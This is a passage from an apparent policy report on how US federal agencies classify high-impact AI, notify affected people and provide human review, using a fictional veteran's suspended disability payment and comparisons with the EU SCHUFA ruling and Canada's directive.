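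Kupor partly closed this gap by requiring that the official "would reach the same result" from the source documents. Confirming that means reading those documents, which takes up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. Kupor also asked agencies to establish accuracy through sampling and quality checks "sufficient to support the official's reliance". But an official who relies on an output because other outputs proved accurate has not independently reviewed the case at hand. The two conditions are in tension, and a busy agency will probably rely on sampling and quality checks because they take less time.

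Kupor applied the test to common uses of AI in hiring. These assessments are OPM's views. OPM consulted OMB in developing them, but they are not official OMB determinations.

| Use of AI | Usually not high-impact if | High-impact if |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting job announcements | An official reviews, revises and adopts the draft | The official adopts it without substantive, documented review |
| Screening résumés and eligibility documents | An official decides from the whole file | Officials in practice ratify the output |
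| Recommending which applicants are unqualified | An official checks the reasons against the application | The official's recorded reasons merely restate the AI's |
| Scoring and ranking candidates | An official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the candidate's answers | The official cannot review how the AI produced the score |
| Checking files before a final offer | The AI points out administrative gaps and staff verify them | The output influences a candidate's rating, ranking or performance-based eligibility |

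The entry on scoring is the most surprising. A candidate's place in a ranking can decide whether a manager considers the application, yet Kupor would usually not treat the ranking as a principal basis for that outcome. The official may even review only a summary of how the AI derived the scores.

Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, welcomed the clear instructions but objected to the central argument. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), he pointed out that a tool can have a very significant effect on an outcome without counting as high-impact. His main example was AI that assesses applicants, summarises their files and makes recommendations about them, which will plausibly have a large effect on who gets the job. He added that the high-impact label does not forbid a tool and only requires sensible safeguards.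 Kupor also reminded agencies that the label is "not a prohibition on adoption".

Kupor had anticipated part of the objection, writing that human oversight does not by itself exempt a use and that an output remains a principal basis where officials approve it without independent review. This is consistent with OMB's statement about human oversight and addresses rubber-stamping, at least on paper, but not Anex-Ries's point about influence. A conscientious official can read the whole file and still interpret it based on the AI's summary, and people often defer to a machine's suggestion without noticing.

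### Review before the decision instead of after it

The minimum practices guarantee human review and appeal only for high-impact uses. If an agency follows Kupor's reasoning, a use is no longer high-impact when an employee does a thorough enough check before the decision, so the affected person can lose their claim to human review afterward.

There is a case for this. If an official has really decided an application on its merits, the applicant is in the same position as applicants before AI and can use whatever remedies exist for officials' mistakes. Kupor told agencies to keep a route open for reconsidering adverse eligibility decisions, although he added in a footnote that this creates no new process or right. An extra appeal for every decision that involved software would be expensive and might not find many errors.

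But an internal check is a poor substitute for a later review, because the affected person takes no part in it. The official sees only the file, and the applicant may know that it is missing a certificate or contains someone else's employment history. A review after the decision lets the applicant supply that information, some of which even a diligent official could not have found alone.

It is also hard to prove that officials review cases independently, which determines whether a use escapes the minimum practices. Practices that would help to check this, such as ongoing monitoring and training for staff who use the system, are mandatory only for high-impact uses. Under Kupor's model paperwork, an agency does commit to revisit its determination if testing or audits show that the review controls are not working. However, OPM offers that language as a convenience, and an agency that never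 audits its reviewers will not discover that the controls are failing.

### How agencies have applied the test

The 2025 inventory contains 445 high-impact uses, about 12% of the total. According to Government Executive, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) reported 215 of them, or 48%, and they make up well over half of VA's own list. An earlier report by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the number of VA's high-impact tools in development or operation at 174.

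In 2024, agencies reported 351 uses that affected rights or safety, or 16.5% of that year's inventory. The number has since risen, but the share has fallen, partly because NASA newly reported its research projects. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the two years. Of the matched uses that agencies classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 (85%) kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it. For more than half of those 32, the agency said the output was not a principal basis for a decision. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, and the downgraded uses included machine learning that sorts threats for FBI field offices. Eight other uses gained such a label in 2025.

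So most classifications survived the change of administration. How agencies treat uses on OMB's list of presumed high-impact categories matters more. FedScoop found 110 entries across the government that agencies had marked as presumed high-impact but determined were not. Counting them all as high-impact would have raised the total by a quarter.

The Department of Homeland Security has often determined that AI uses presumed to be high-impact are not. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that the department's January inventory listed 51 active uses as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact, and 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. For most of the 46, the department explained that the AI only supported a decision. Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 86 law enforcement uses, of which the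 department classed only 35 as high-impact.

One of the 46 is ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that helps deportation officers extract information from records such as warrants. The department's reason was that the tool produces only standardised address data, which is not a principal basis for any significant decision. That may be true of the decision to arrest someone, which could rest on the warrant, but it is less convincing for the decision about which address to visit. If the address is wrong, the tool's output will affect the people who live there, and the warrant will not be the reason officers came to them. By contrast, VA classed a voice bot for its call centres as high-impact. Both departments may have good reasons, but they seem unlikely to be applying the same standard.

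The classifications also changed after publication. FedScoop found that several agencies altered their inventories around the compliance deadline of 3 April 2026, and some removed high-impact labels. Homeland Security published its changes in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers, gave no reason, and erased its earlier entries about safeguards. The department also downgraded a visa database that uses facial recognition to detect fraud, saying that it works as an advanced search function and is not a principal basis for any decision. It upgraded one tool that airport security staff use for screening to high-impact.

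None of this proves that the department downgraded tools to avoid the deadline, since a second review of a system can reach a different answer in good faith. But Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology fairly complained that the decision about the traveller tool came with the least explanation, though it needed the most. A traveller whom the tool misidentifies cannot tell whether the agency found that the output mattered less than it had thought or simply stopped reporting.

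Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventories for Brookings, told FedScoop that the definition was extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler thought that "principal basis" could confuse some officials and give others a loophole, because high-impact systems usually inform a person's decision and it can be hard to say how much the system contributed. She suggested asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. The 2024 memorandum, to which she contributed, used the same phrase, but the phrase mattered less there because the memorandum's presumption was wider.

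Her question would be easier to answer, but it would cover far more systems, including tools that merely sort documents or correct spelling in a case file. Some commenters in 2023 thought that even the draft's looser definition would cover innocuous uses. A more modest change would be to restore the 2024 presumption for AI that significantly influences a listed decision, and to require agencies to publish a reason whenever they rebut it. This would exclude harmless tools and still require the agency to explain itself in cases like ELITE.

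### The SCHUFA ruling

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar problem in December 2023, in Case C-634/21. SCHUFA is a private German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, known in the case as OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA for the information used to produce the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

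Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two, the person can still obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. On its face, the "solely" test is easier to avoid than the "principal basis" test, because almost any human contribution would seem to take a decision outside Article 22.

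The Court held that calculating a score like SCHUFA's is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score led to refusal almost every time. The Court was concerned that otherwise the lender would make the decision without knowing how the score worked, while SCHUFA would know but have no duty to tell the applicant. It left the German court to decide whether national law validly allowed such scoring under one of the exceptions.

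Kupor and the Court would probably agree about an employee who simply follows a score, and about one who reaches a conclusion independently, since that person does not draw strongly on the score. But their tests call for different evidence. An investigator can judge how strongly a lender draws on a score from what usually happens to people with low scores. Under Kupor's test, the evidence of what justified a decision is mainly the documented record, which the agency itself writes. An agency whose staff followed the AI in 99 cases out of 100 might still have a well-reasoned file for each. That rate would not prove undue reliance, because a careful official should often agree with an accurate model, but it would be a good reason to look more closely.

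The ruling concerned two separate companies, so it is less clear how it applies when one agency both produces a score and acts on it. The GDPR also does not help someone in Minnesota dealing with VA. But where the GDPR applies, a person can enforce Article 22 in court, whereas nobody outside government can enforce OMB's memorandum.

### Testing the suspended payment

The veteran's case passes the early stages easily. VA is not an intelligence agency, the hypothetical system counts as AI, and losing a monthly disability payment is plainly a significant effect. Fraud detection and continued eligibility for benefits are both on OMB's list. Under the 2024 wording, the system would have been presumed to affect rights if it significantly influenced the suspension, and only the Chief AI Officer could have decided otherwise.

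Under the 2025 memorandum, whether the flag was a principal basis for suspending the payment depends on what the employee did. If the employee saw the flag and suspended the payment without opening the file, the flag supplied the justification and was a principal basis on any sensible reading, including Kupor's. The question is harder if the employee opened the file, noticed that the psychologist's address was in Texas and recorded that as the reason. Kupor's guidance covers only hiring, but by analogy the flag would still be a principal basis if the employee repeated the AI's reason without checking it against the evidence. A real check would have included looking for the appointment records, which would probably have cleared the veteran. Errors like this one are therefore most likely to survive when nobody reviews the case independently, which is also when the veteran has the strongest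 claim to protection.

VA classifies the system once for the whole use, largely from how the process is supposed to work. If VA's procedures require employees to examine each file before suspending a payment, an official could determine that the fraud system is not high-impact. That determination would also cover the veteran whose file the employee never opened. It would stand until VA discovered that its staff were skipping the check, and the veteran cannot point this out because they do not know that AI was involved. VA's record is somewhat encouraging, since it has labelled far more of its systems high-impact than any other agency.

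## Notice

The veteran in the running example cannot object to the fraud system without first learning that VA used one. In its 2024 memorandum, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) required agencies to describe such systems in their AI use case inventories, tell people about the AI when they used a service that relied on it, and notify individuals when the AI led to a decision against them. Notice that an agency used AI differs from an explanation, which gives the reasons for a decision, and a letter can include either one without the other.

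### What the 2024 memorandum required

An agency had to explain in its inventory, in plain language, what the system did, so that the entry could serve as notice to users and the general public. It could withhold private information and sensitive details of law enforcement or national security work. If it left a use out of the public inventory, it still had to ensure "adequate transparency", which OMB did not define.

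The notice for people using a service had to include a direct way to reach the inventory entry. The notice itself, such as an airport sign about face scans or a line on a web form, could therefore be short and leave the details to the entry.

Notice of this kind suits systems that people can see or hear. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a translation tool in immigration interviews, according to FedScoop. An interviewee who knows that software is translating can ask the officer to repeat an important question, or have someone check a disputed answer later. The veteran never sees or hears the fraud system. VA could have mentioned the system on the claim form, but a claimant who reads that AI may check their claim still cannot tell, months later, whether the AI caused a problem.

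Notice of an adverse decision filled that gap, but only for rights-impacting AI. Besides the contact details and information on appeals, OMB told agencies to consider when to send the notice and whether to provide it in several languages or other formats, but it set no deadline. In a footnote, it accepted that immediate notice might be inappropriate or impractical during an active law enforcement investigation, and suggested that an agency might disclose its use of AI later, for instance before a defendant's trial. That is workable in a criminal case, but a benefits investigation may end without a trial, and OMB did not specify when the agency would then have to tell the person. VA could have tried to rely on the footnote in the veteran's case, but the argument would have been weak because its letter had already revealed the investigation.

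OMB did little to check whether agencies sent these notices. In its *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), OMB asked how agencies notified people who interacted with an AI-enabled service, but did not ask about notices of adverse decisions. OMB dropped the question about notice for AI-enabled services from the 2025 inventory.

### What an explanation can contain

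In another footnote, OMB set a standard for the explanations agencies already had to give, without adding a new duty to explain decisions. Explanations should be technologically valid, useful and as simple as possible, even if they only describe the data and the system in general terms. Higher-risk decisions should come with fuller explanations.

How much an agency can explain depends on the model. Logistic regression, which VA uses to sort patients by risk, adds up weighted factors, so an analyst can work out which factor raised a patient's score the most. In a large neural network, many values interact, and the available methods often only estimate which inputs mattered. Language models can also write a fluent explanation that has little to do with how they produced the output. An agency that copied such an explanation into a letter would fail OMB's test of technological validity.

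For most people, the facts that went into a decision matter more than the exact calculation. VA could write that its system "examines medical questionnaires for signs of fraud", which would satisfy a loose reading of the footnote but be almost useless to the veteran. If VA wrote that the system compared the veteran's address with the psychologist's, it would also be describing the data behind the decision, and the veteran could respond without knowing how much weight the system gave to distance.

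### A notice for the suspended payment

Under the 2024 memorandum, VA might have sent the veteran this letter, which is as fictional as the rest of the case:

> We have suspended your monthly disability compensation while we look into possible fraud. We have not decided that you did anything wrong. We used an artificial intelligence (AI) system to check the medical questionnaire that supports your claim. The system flagged it, mainly because your psychologist's office in Texas is a long way from your home in Minnesota. A VA employee then suspended the payment. If there is a good reason for the distance, please tell us by calling the number at the top of this letter, writing to us or visiting your regional office. Records of your appointments would help. You can appeal the suspension. The enclosed sheet explains how to do this and how long you have. You can also ask for this letter in another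 language, in large print or in Braille.

To comply with OMB's terms, VA would have needed to disclose that AI led to the suspension and give a means of contact and information about the right to appeal. Unless some other law required it to give reasons, VA could have left out the sentence about Texas, although the letter would have lost most of its practical value.

A veteran who receives only the ordinary suspension letter might try to prove that the illness is real by sending treatment records or statements from relatives, which would not resolve a question about distance. With the fuller letter, the veteran could send the records of the video appointments and ask whether the employee had looked for them before suspending the payment. The veteran could also ask VA to note the explanation on the file so that the same address does not cause another suspension.

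The letter would also let the veteran look up the system in the inventory and see whether VA had classified it as high-impact, which determines whether the other minimum practices apply.

Notices would help people compare cases too. If several veterans with remote psychologists brought similar notices to the same county veterans' officer, the officer could spot the pattern and report it to VA. With ordinary letters, each case would look like a separate suspicion about one person. Even a notice that gave no reason would help, because the officer would know that the suspensions might have a common source.

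### What the 2025 memorandum left

Vought dropped the requirement for individual notice, so VA could comply fully with the 2025 memorandum by sending its ordinary letter without mentioning AI. Agencies may still choose to tell people about AI, because Vought encouraged them to develop their own practices. A statute or the Constitution may also require notice of the decision itself.

Two other provisions are related to notice. Agencies must give end users and the public a way to submit feedback on high-impact AI, where appropriate, but veterans who have never heard of a system are unlikely to comment on it. Vought also told agencies to aim, in their internal policies, for models that are "inherently more explainable, where possible", but he did not require agencies to explain anything to the people affected. An agency that chooses such models will at least find it easier to give reasons when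 other law requires them.

Outside pilot programmes, this leaves the inventory as the only form of notice that the memorandum guarantees, and even that has exceptions.

### The inventory as public notice

On its 2025 form, OMB asks agencies to state in each entry, among other things, when the system went into operation, who supplied it, what data were used to train and test it, whether it involves personal information, and which demographic variables the model uses. OMB directed agencies to write in plain language where appropriate and to avoid acronyms. It let them withhold entries that the law protects from disclosure, but did not let them withhold entries to avoid embarrassment or hide a mistake.

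Ordinary readers will have trouble finding this information. Each agency posts its inventory as a machine-readable data file, and OMB publishes the combined version on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) says that it would take an "eagle-eyed citizen" to come across the list, and that most descriptions are one sentence long. One of its examples is a system that the Federal Bureau of Prisons is developing to assess the potential for misconduct among newly admitted prisoners, few of whom will have much chance to browse a government data file.

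The veteran has internet access but would still have to guess which of VA's listed use cases described the fraud system. VA listed 367 for 2025, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

In practice, people often hear about these systems from the press. MyBaseGuide's *VA’s Review of Over 1 Million Disability Claims Sparks Concern* reported that when veterans learned of VA's plan to check disability questionnaires, they first asked whether VA would reopen their old claims. The worry came from early press coverage, and Kime later reported that the review would not include past filings. A clear public notice could have settled this at the start. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, described similarly piecemeal news coverage of the tools that immigration agents use, including licence plate readers and the face recognition app Mobile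 Fortify.

#### Blank answers on safeguards

The inventory could be more useful as a record of safeguards, if agencies filled it in. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register built from OMB's file, counted the answers that agencies gave for their 445 high-impact uses:

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | Left blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
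| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | – | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | – | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | – | 318 |
| Staff training | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |
| Public consultation | 47 | 81 | – | 317 |

About 71% of the answers are blank. That share is nearly the same in every row, so agencies seem to have either completed the whole risk section or skipped it.

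An agency may have a safeguard in place even if it left the answer blank. It may also have been allowed to leave the answer blank, because OMB requires these answers only for high-impact uses that an agency has fully deployed. VA listed 215 high-impact uses, but by MeriTalk's count only 138 of all its entries were deployed, so at least 77 of its high-impact uses did not need the answers. If all 77 are among the blanks, about 240 blanks remain in each row, and some of those will belong to undeployed systems at VA or elsewhere. An answer of "in progress" does not show that an agency missed the deadline, because agencies had to post their inventories in January 2026 and had until April to put the safeguards in place.

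The count depends on how AI Analytics sorted agencies' free-text answers into common categories. Its overall totals match those published elsewhere, but its figures for the stages of development fall 338 short of the total. Global Government Forum's count of deployed and pilot uses is higher by exactly 338, so AI Analytics probably missed one of the labels for active systems. This does not affect the table, where every row adds up to 445.

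The reason for a blank makes little difference to someone affected by one of these systems, because they cannot tell from the entry whether anyone tested the system or whether they can appeal.

#### Homeland Security's entries

The Department of Homeland Security now gives the public more information than it used to. Its 2024 AI inventory listed 158 active uses, up from 67 the year before. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* called this a significant achievement. Early inventories were poor across the government, and GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it examined for fiscal year 2022.

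FedScoop found that the department's July 2026 update filled in most of the missing answers about safeguards, but also made changes that would be hard for an outsider to follow. The department deleted without explanation the entry for an assistant, in use since December 2024, that helped airport security staff sort the public's questions. It listed ICE's translation tool as deployed since June 2025, although the January inventory had placed it at an earlier stage. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology praised the detail in the new entry but objected that ICE had used the tool in interviews for a year before the public could learn of it.

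ICE also reclassified its licence plate reader from operational use back to a pilot and removed its answers about safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress". Pilots are supposed to include notice and choice "when possible", but it is hard to see how ICE would offer either to passing drivers. The new label may be accurate, but it leaves drivers with less information than before.

According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), the DHS inspector general found 66 AI uses on the department's internal inventory that the department had left out of public reporting without formal justification.

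Outside reviewers have reached different conclusions about the department's compliance. EconoTimes reported that in February 2026 GAO found the required information in the January inventory. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) of the Brennan Center concluded in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. According to EconoTimes, they argued that the public cannot assess the risks and effects of particular systems from the inventory.

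The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. GAO checked whether the information was there, two months before the deadline for safeguards. An agency can answer every question on the form without telling the public much. For example, when asked about monitoring Mobile Fortify for harm to privacy and civil rights, the department answered, "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." It gave no results or error rate, so a person whom the app has misidentified learns almost nothing from the answer, even though an auditor can mark the field as complete.

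In the same entry, ICE disclosed that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the models behind the app, which sends its images to matching systems run by Customs and Border Protection. A lawyer or journalist could use that disclosure to ask good questions. The inventory works reasonably well for such readers, who have time to compare entries and versions, but poorly as notice to the person affected, because it describes systems and that person needs to know about a decision.

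### Canada's directive

Canada kept individual notice and varied the details by level of risk. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in April 2024, a department must tell people before a decision that an automated system will make it "in whole or in part". The notice must be prominent, in plain language, and in every channel the department uses to provide the service. After the decision, the department must give the people affected a meaningful explanation of how and why the decision was made. Departments must also publish the results of the impact assessment that sets a system's risk level.

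An appendix specifies the notice and explanation required at each level. The Government of Canada's draft guide, *How should I implement an Automated Decision System*, gives examples. For a Level IV system, the department would post a notice on its website and in any online application. It would also link to a description of the system's role, training data and decision criteria. For a Level I system that only made recommendations, the department would not have to provide an explanation. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) contains amendments proposed that November, so the requirements may have changed since.

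Because of the phrase "in part", a Canadian department cannot avoid notice by arguing that an employee made the final decision. OMB's 2024 notice, by contrast, applied only when the use of AI resulted in an adverse decision and the output was a principal basis for it. Under a rule like Canada's, VA would probably have had to disclose the fraud system before suspending the payment, whatever the employee did with the flag.

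Canada's rule has large gaps of its own. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists the Canada Revenue Agency, which makes decisions about a very large number of people, among the excluded institutions. The directive also leaves out systems that a department developed or bought before April 2020 and has not significantly modified, so an old fraud model can keep running without notice to the people it affects.

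France has gone further by putting the duty in a statute. Sanders and Schneier report that its Digital Republic Act of 2016 requires the government to notify people affected by automated administrative decisions.

### The case against individual notice

Fraud investigators have good reason to worry that notice will help people commit fraud. If VA tells veterans that a distant psychologist triggers a flag, a dishonest company can put a local address on its forms. The harm depends on how easily someone can fake the indicator, and a year of appointment records is much harder to fake than an address. An agency could also keep a sensitive indicator secret and still disclose that it used AI, which would give a fraudster little help.

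OMB seems to have taken this view in 2024, when it exempted anti-fraud systems from the opt-out but not from individual notice. Secrecy would protect very little in the veteran's case, because VA has already told the veteran about the investigation and a VA official publicly named distance as a warning sign during the debate over the real tool.

Notice can do harm in other settings. Sanders and Schneier describe an AI system that VA is developing to listen to calls to its crisis line for veterans, search external databases for information and assess the caller's risk of suicide. A warning at the start of the call might lead someone in danger to hang up. Without one, the caller would not know that VA was consulting outside records. VA might do better to publicise the system widely in advance than to interrupt the call. The risk that a caller will hang up is a reason to be flexible about notice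 on contact, but it has little bearing on a letter sent after an adverse decision.

Another objection is that nobody reads notices. This is persuasive for a line on a website or a sign in a busy hall, and it fully applies to the inventory. A letter about a stopped payment is much more likely to get the recipient's attention. It is less certain that many recipients would understand a sentence about AI or act on it, and the federal duty did not last long enough to test this. But a recipient can show the letter to someone who knows what to ask. In the Blueprint's Medicaid example, the client's lawyer was the one who needed to know about the algorithm.

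The most serious difficulty is that AI is becoming part of nearly every office process. OMB called AI "more ubiquitous" when it explained why agencies need not list every use of commercial software separately. If every federal letter ended with a line about the possible use of AI, readers would learn nothing from it. This risk is greater with Canada's broad trigger than it was with OMB's narrower one. OMB's trigger would exclude spelling checkers and meeting transcripts, but it made notice depend on the agency's judgement about how much the AI had influenced the decision.

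A better rule might require notice in a broad range of cases and require that notice to be specific. The agency would have to name the system and describe what it contributed to the case, such as a flag, a score or a summary of the evidence. It would need to record which systems it used on which files, which takes extra work. But the 2025 memorandum already requires agencies to monitor high-impact AI for adverse effects, and that is difficult to do properly without knowing which decisions a system influenced.

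## Human review

If the veteran learns that distance triggered the flag and sends in the appointment records, a person at VA still has to read them. In a human review, that person takes a fresh look at the case, decides whether the outcome is right for the veteran, and must be able to change it if it is wrong. The 2024 memorandum calls this "human consideration" and the 2025 memorandum calls it "human review". Neither defines its term, and both say little about the quality of the review except that it should be timely.

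People take part in AI decisions in several other ways, which are easy to confuse with review:

| Human role | When it happens | What the employee looks at | In the suspended payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | While the system is in use | The system's outputs and performance | A VA manager notices that the system flags many veterans with remote psychologists |
| Sign-off | Before the decision | The AI output and, ideally, the file | An employee sees the flag and suspends the payment |
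| Fallback | When the system fails | The work the system would have done | Staff check questionnaires by hand during an outage |
| Review | After AI has affected the case | The individual's case, including new evidence | A second employee reads the appointment records and restores the payment |

The employee who suspended the veteran's payment was already a "human in the loop". If VA cited that employee's involvement when the veteran asked for a review, it would be treating the original decision as the review.

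### The oversight and training clauses

In 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to give the operators of an AI system enough training, assessment and oversight to interpret and act on its output. Agencies also had to combat automation bias, which OMB defined as undue trust in a computer's suggestions, including ignoring or failing to look for contradictory information. An employee who sees the flag and never looks for appointment records fits that definition. Vought kept the requirement for periodic training specific to the system but dropped the reference to automation bias.

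Agencies also no longer have to identify, as they did in 2024, which decisions need extra oversight. Vought asks more loosely for oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases". He requires a fail-safe to limit the damage if the system goes wrong, but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". In a benefits system, a fail-safe could be a rule that payments continue until an employee has opened the file.

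All these duties concern the agency's staff and systems. VA could train its fraud team every year, have a supervisor sample the flags and build in a fail-safe, all without anyone reopening the veteran's file. Only the separate clause on review and appeal focuses on the affected person.

The training clause covers "operators" of the AI, which may not include a reviewer in another office who never uses the fraud system. That reviewer could decide whether a flag was wrong without having learned what errors the system tends to make.

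### What a review needs

Laws and official guidance often call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies from around the world and found seven that did so. None defined "meaningful", but together they suggested that the person must be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without relying on the algorithm. A review after the decision also needs enough time and some independence from whoever decided first.

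A reviewer who sees only a fraud score can accept or reject it but has no evidence to check it against. VA's reviewer would need the medical questionnaire, the veteran's explanation and the appointment records.

Reviewers must be able to overturn decisions in practice as well as on paper. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding a system should not harm the careers of staff whose managers measure how many cases they complete. Staff may also worry about blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, which is consistent with judges expecting less blame for a mistake if the algorithm had recommended the decision. A fraud flag could discourage leniency, since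 staff may expect more blame for ignoring a warning and restoring a fraudulent payment than for following procedure and leaving an honest veteran's payments suspended.

Human reviewers need enough time even when no AI is involved. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court staff check the paperwork. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, estimated that staff at the Los Angeles Superior Court spend an average of four minutes per case checking more than a dozen requirements. The files average about 55 pages. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have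 corrected first. The research assistants who did the audit spent about 14 minutes per case.

The reviewer should not be the employee who made the first decision, since that person would have to admit a mistake to reverse it. Neither memorandum requires this, so the veteran may not get an independent reviewer. Vought's memorandum does require one for an agency's AI impact assessment, and that reviewer must have taken no part in developing the system.

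Finally, the reviewer needs to know what kinds of mistakes the system makes. A general explanation of the model may not help much. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which seeing a model's workings made its errors harder to spot. Telling VA's reviewer that the system often flags remote care would be more useful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests training people on cases where the AI is known to be wrong.

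### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model advice on 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers advise people on claiming food assistance but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked unaided, while the other 94 saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot whose accuracy the researchers set at levels from 53% to 100%.

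On average, the suggestions raised caseworkers' accuracy from 49% to 70%, but wrong suggestions lowered it. On the 35 questions used to compare right and wrong suggestions, caseworkers scored 38% unaided and 18 percentage points lower with a wrong suggestion. On the four easiest questions, which unaided caseworkers answered correctly at least 75% of the time, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. The exact size of that effect is uncertain because there were so few questions, but many caseworkers seem to have given up answers they would have got right alone.

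They also could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their estimates of its accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). They reported following its suggestions about 70% of the time, and their rate of agreement did not vary significantly with its quality, so they also ignored a lot of good advice. Even with a perfect chatbot, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly.

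*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found less deference. Members of the public followed wrong advice from a decision aid in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. These percentages are based on all trials, including those in which the advice was correct, so they understate how often people followed the advice when it was wrong.

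A common problem is that public officials override algorithms for bad reasons. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Most of those judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, the weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although the address did not predict misconduct particularly well. The better judges paid more attention to violent charges and aggravating circumstances. In the veteran's case, a human reviewer might likewise treat the psychologist's Texas address as suspicious, just as the fraud system did.

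*‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a mock predictive policing system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and explanations made no difference to their trust. Officers like these are unlikely to correct a faulty recommendation that matches their prejudices, though they may correct one that surprises them. A VA reviewer who already distrusts video appointments would probably let the flag stand.

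These results show that the number of overrides is a poor measure of review quality. Under some official guidance, according to Green, regulators should treat decisions as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Most of the bail judges would look independent by that standard, even though their disagreements made the decisions worse. An agency would learn more by slipping cases with known errors into its reviewers' work and counting how many they fix.

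### When the reviewer sees the score first

In most agencies, the reviewer will open a file that already contains the AI's output. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested how much this matters by showing people a model's two candidate answers to a question. Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was correct and 61% when it was wrong. The same pattern did not appear when participants answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers.

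Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output, so telling reviewers to be careful is unlikely to be enough. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of decisions made with faulty algorithmic scores, notes earlier findings that time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance, while having to answer to other people reduces it. A reviewer who must send the veteran written reasons may therefore take more care than one who only ticks a box.

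A more direct remedy, which Green considers promising, is to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. VA could give the second employee the questionnaire and appointment records, ask for a preliminary decision in writing, and only then show them the flag.

The reviewer would still not come to the case completely fresh, because they would know that VA had suspended the payment and could guess that something had looked suspicious. They would also eventually need to see the flag to answer the specific concern and report any mistake to the people who run the system. But the record of their provisional view would show whether the flag had changed their mind, and a supervisor could ask why.

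### When the reviewer's own tools use AI

VA already uses software to retrieve evidence for its claims staff, so a reviewer may check one AI system's work with the help of another. Such a review can still be meaningful. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant for the Los Angeles court's default judgments and tested it with 66 law students. The assistant used OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 to recommend whether each legal requirement was met, and cited the passages in the file that supported each recommendation. Each student had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The researchers randomly chose which students could use the assistant.

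Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and about 26% faster. They caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided. The assistant helped most when students had to find the answer in many pages of evidence. One serious error was a creditor asking the court for more than the original complaint allowed. Assisted students caught 94% of these instances, and unaided students caught 61%. There were only 18 instances, so a few cases account for the difference.

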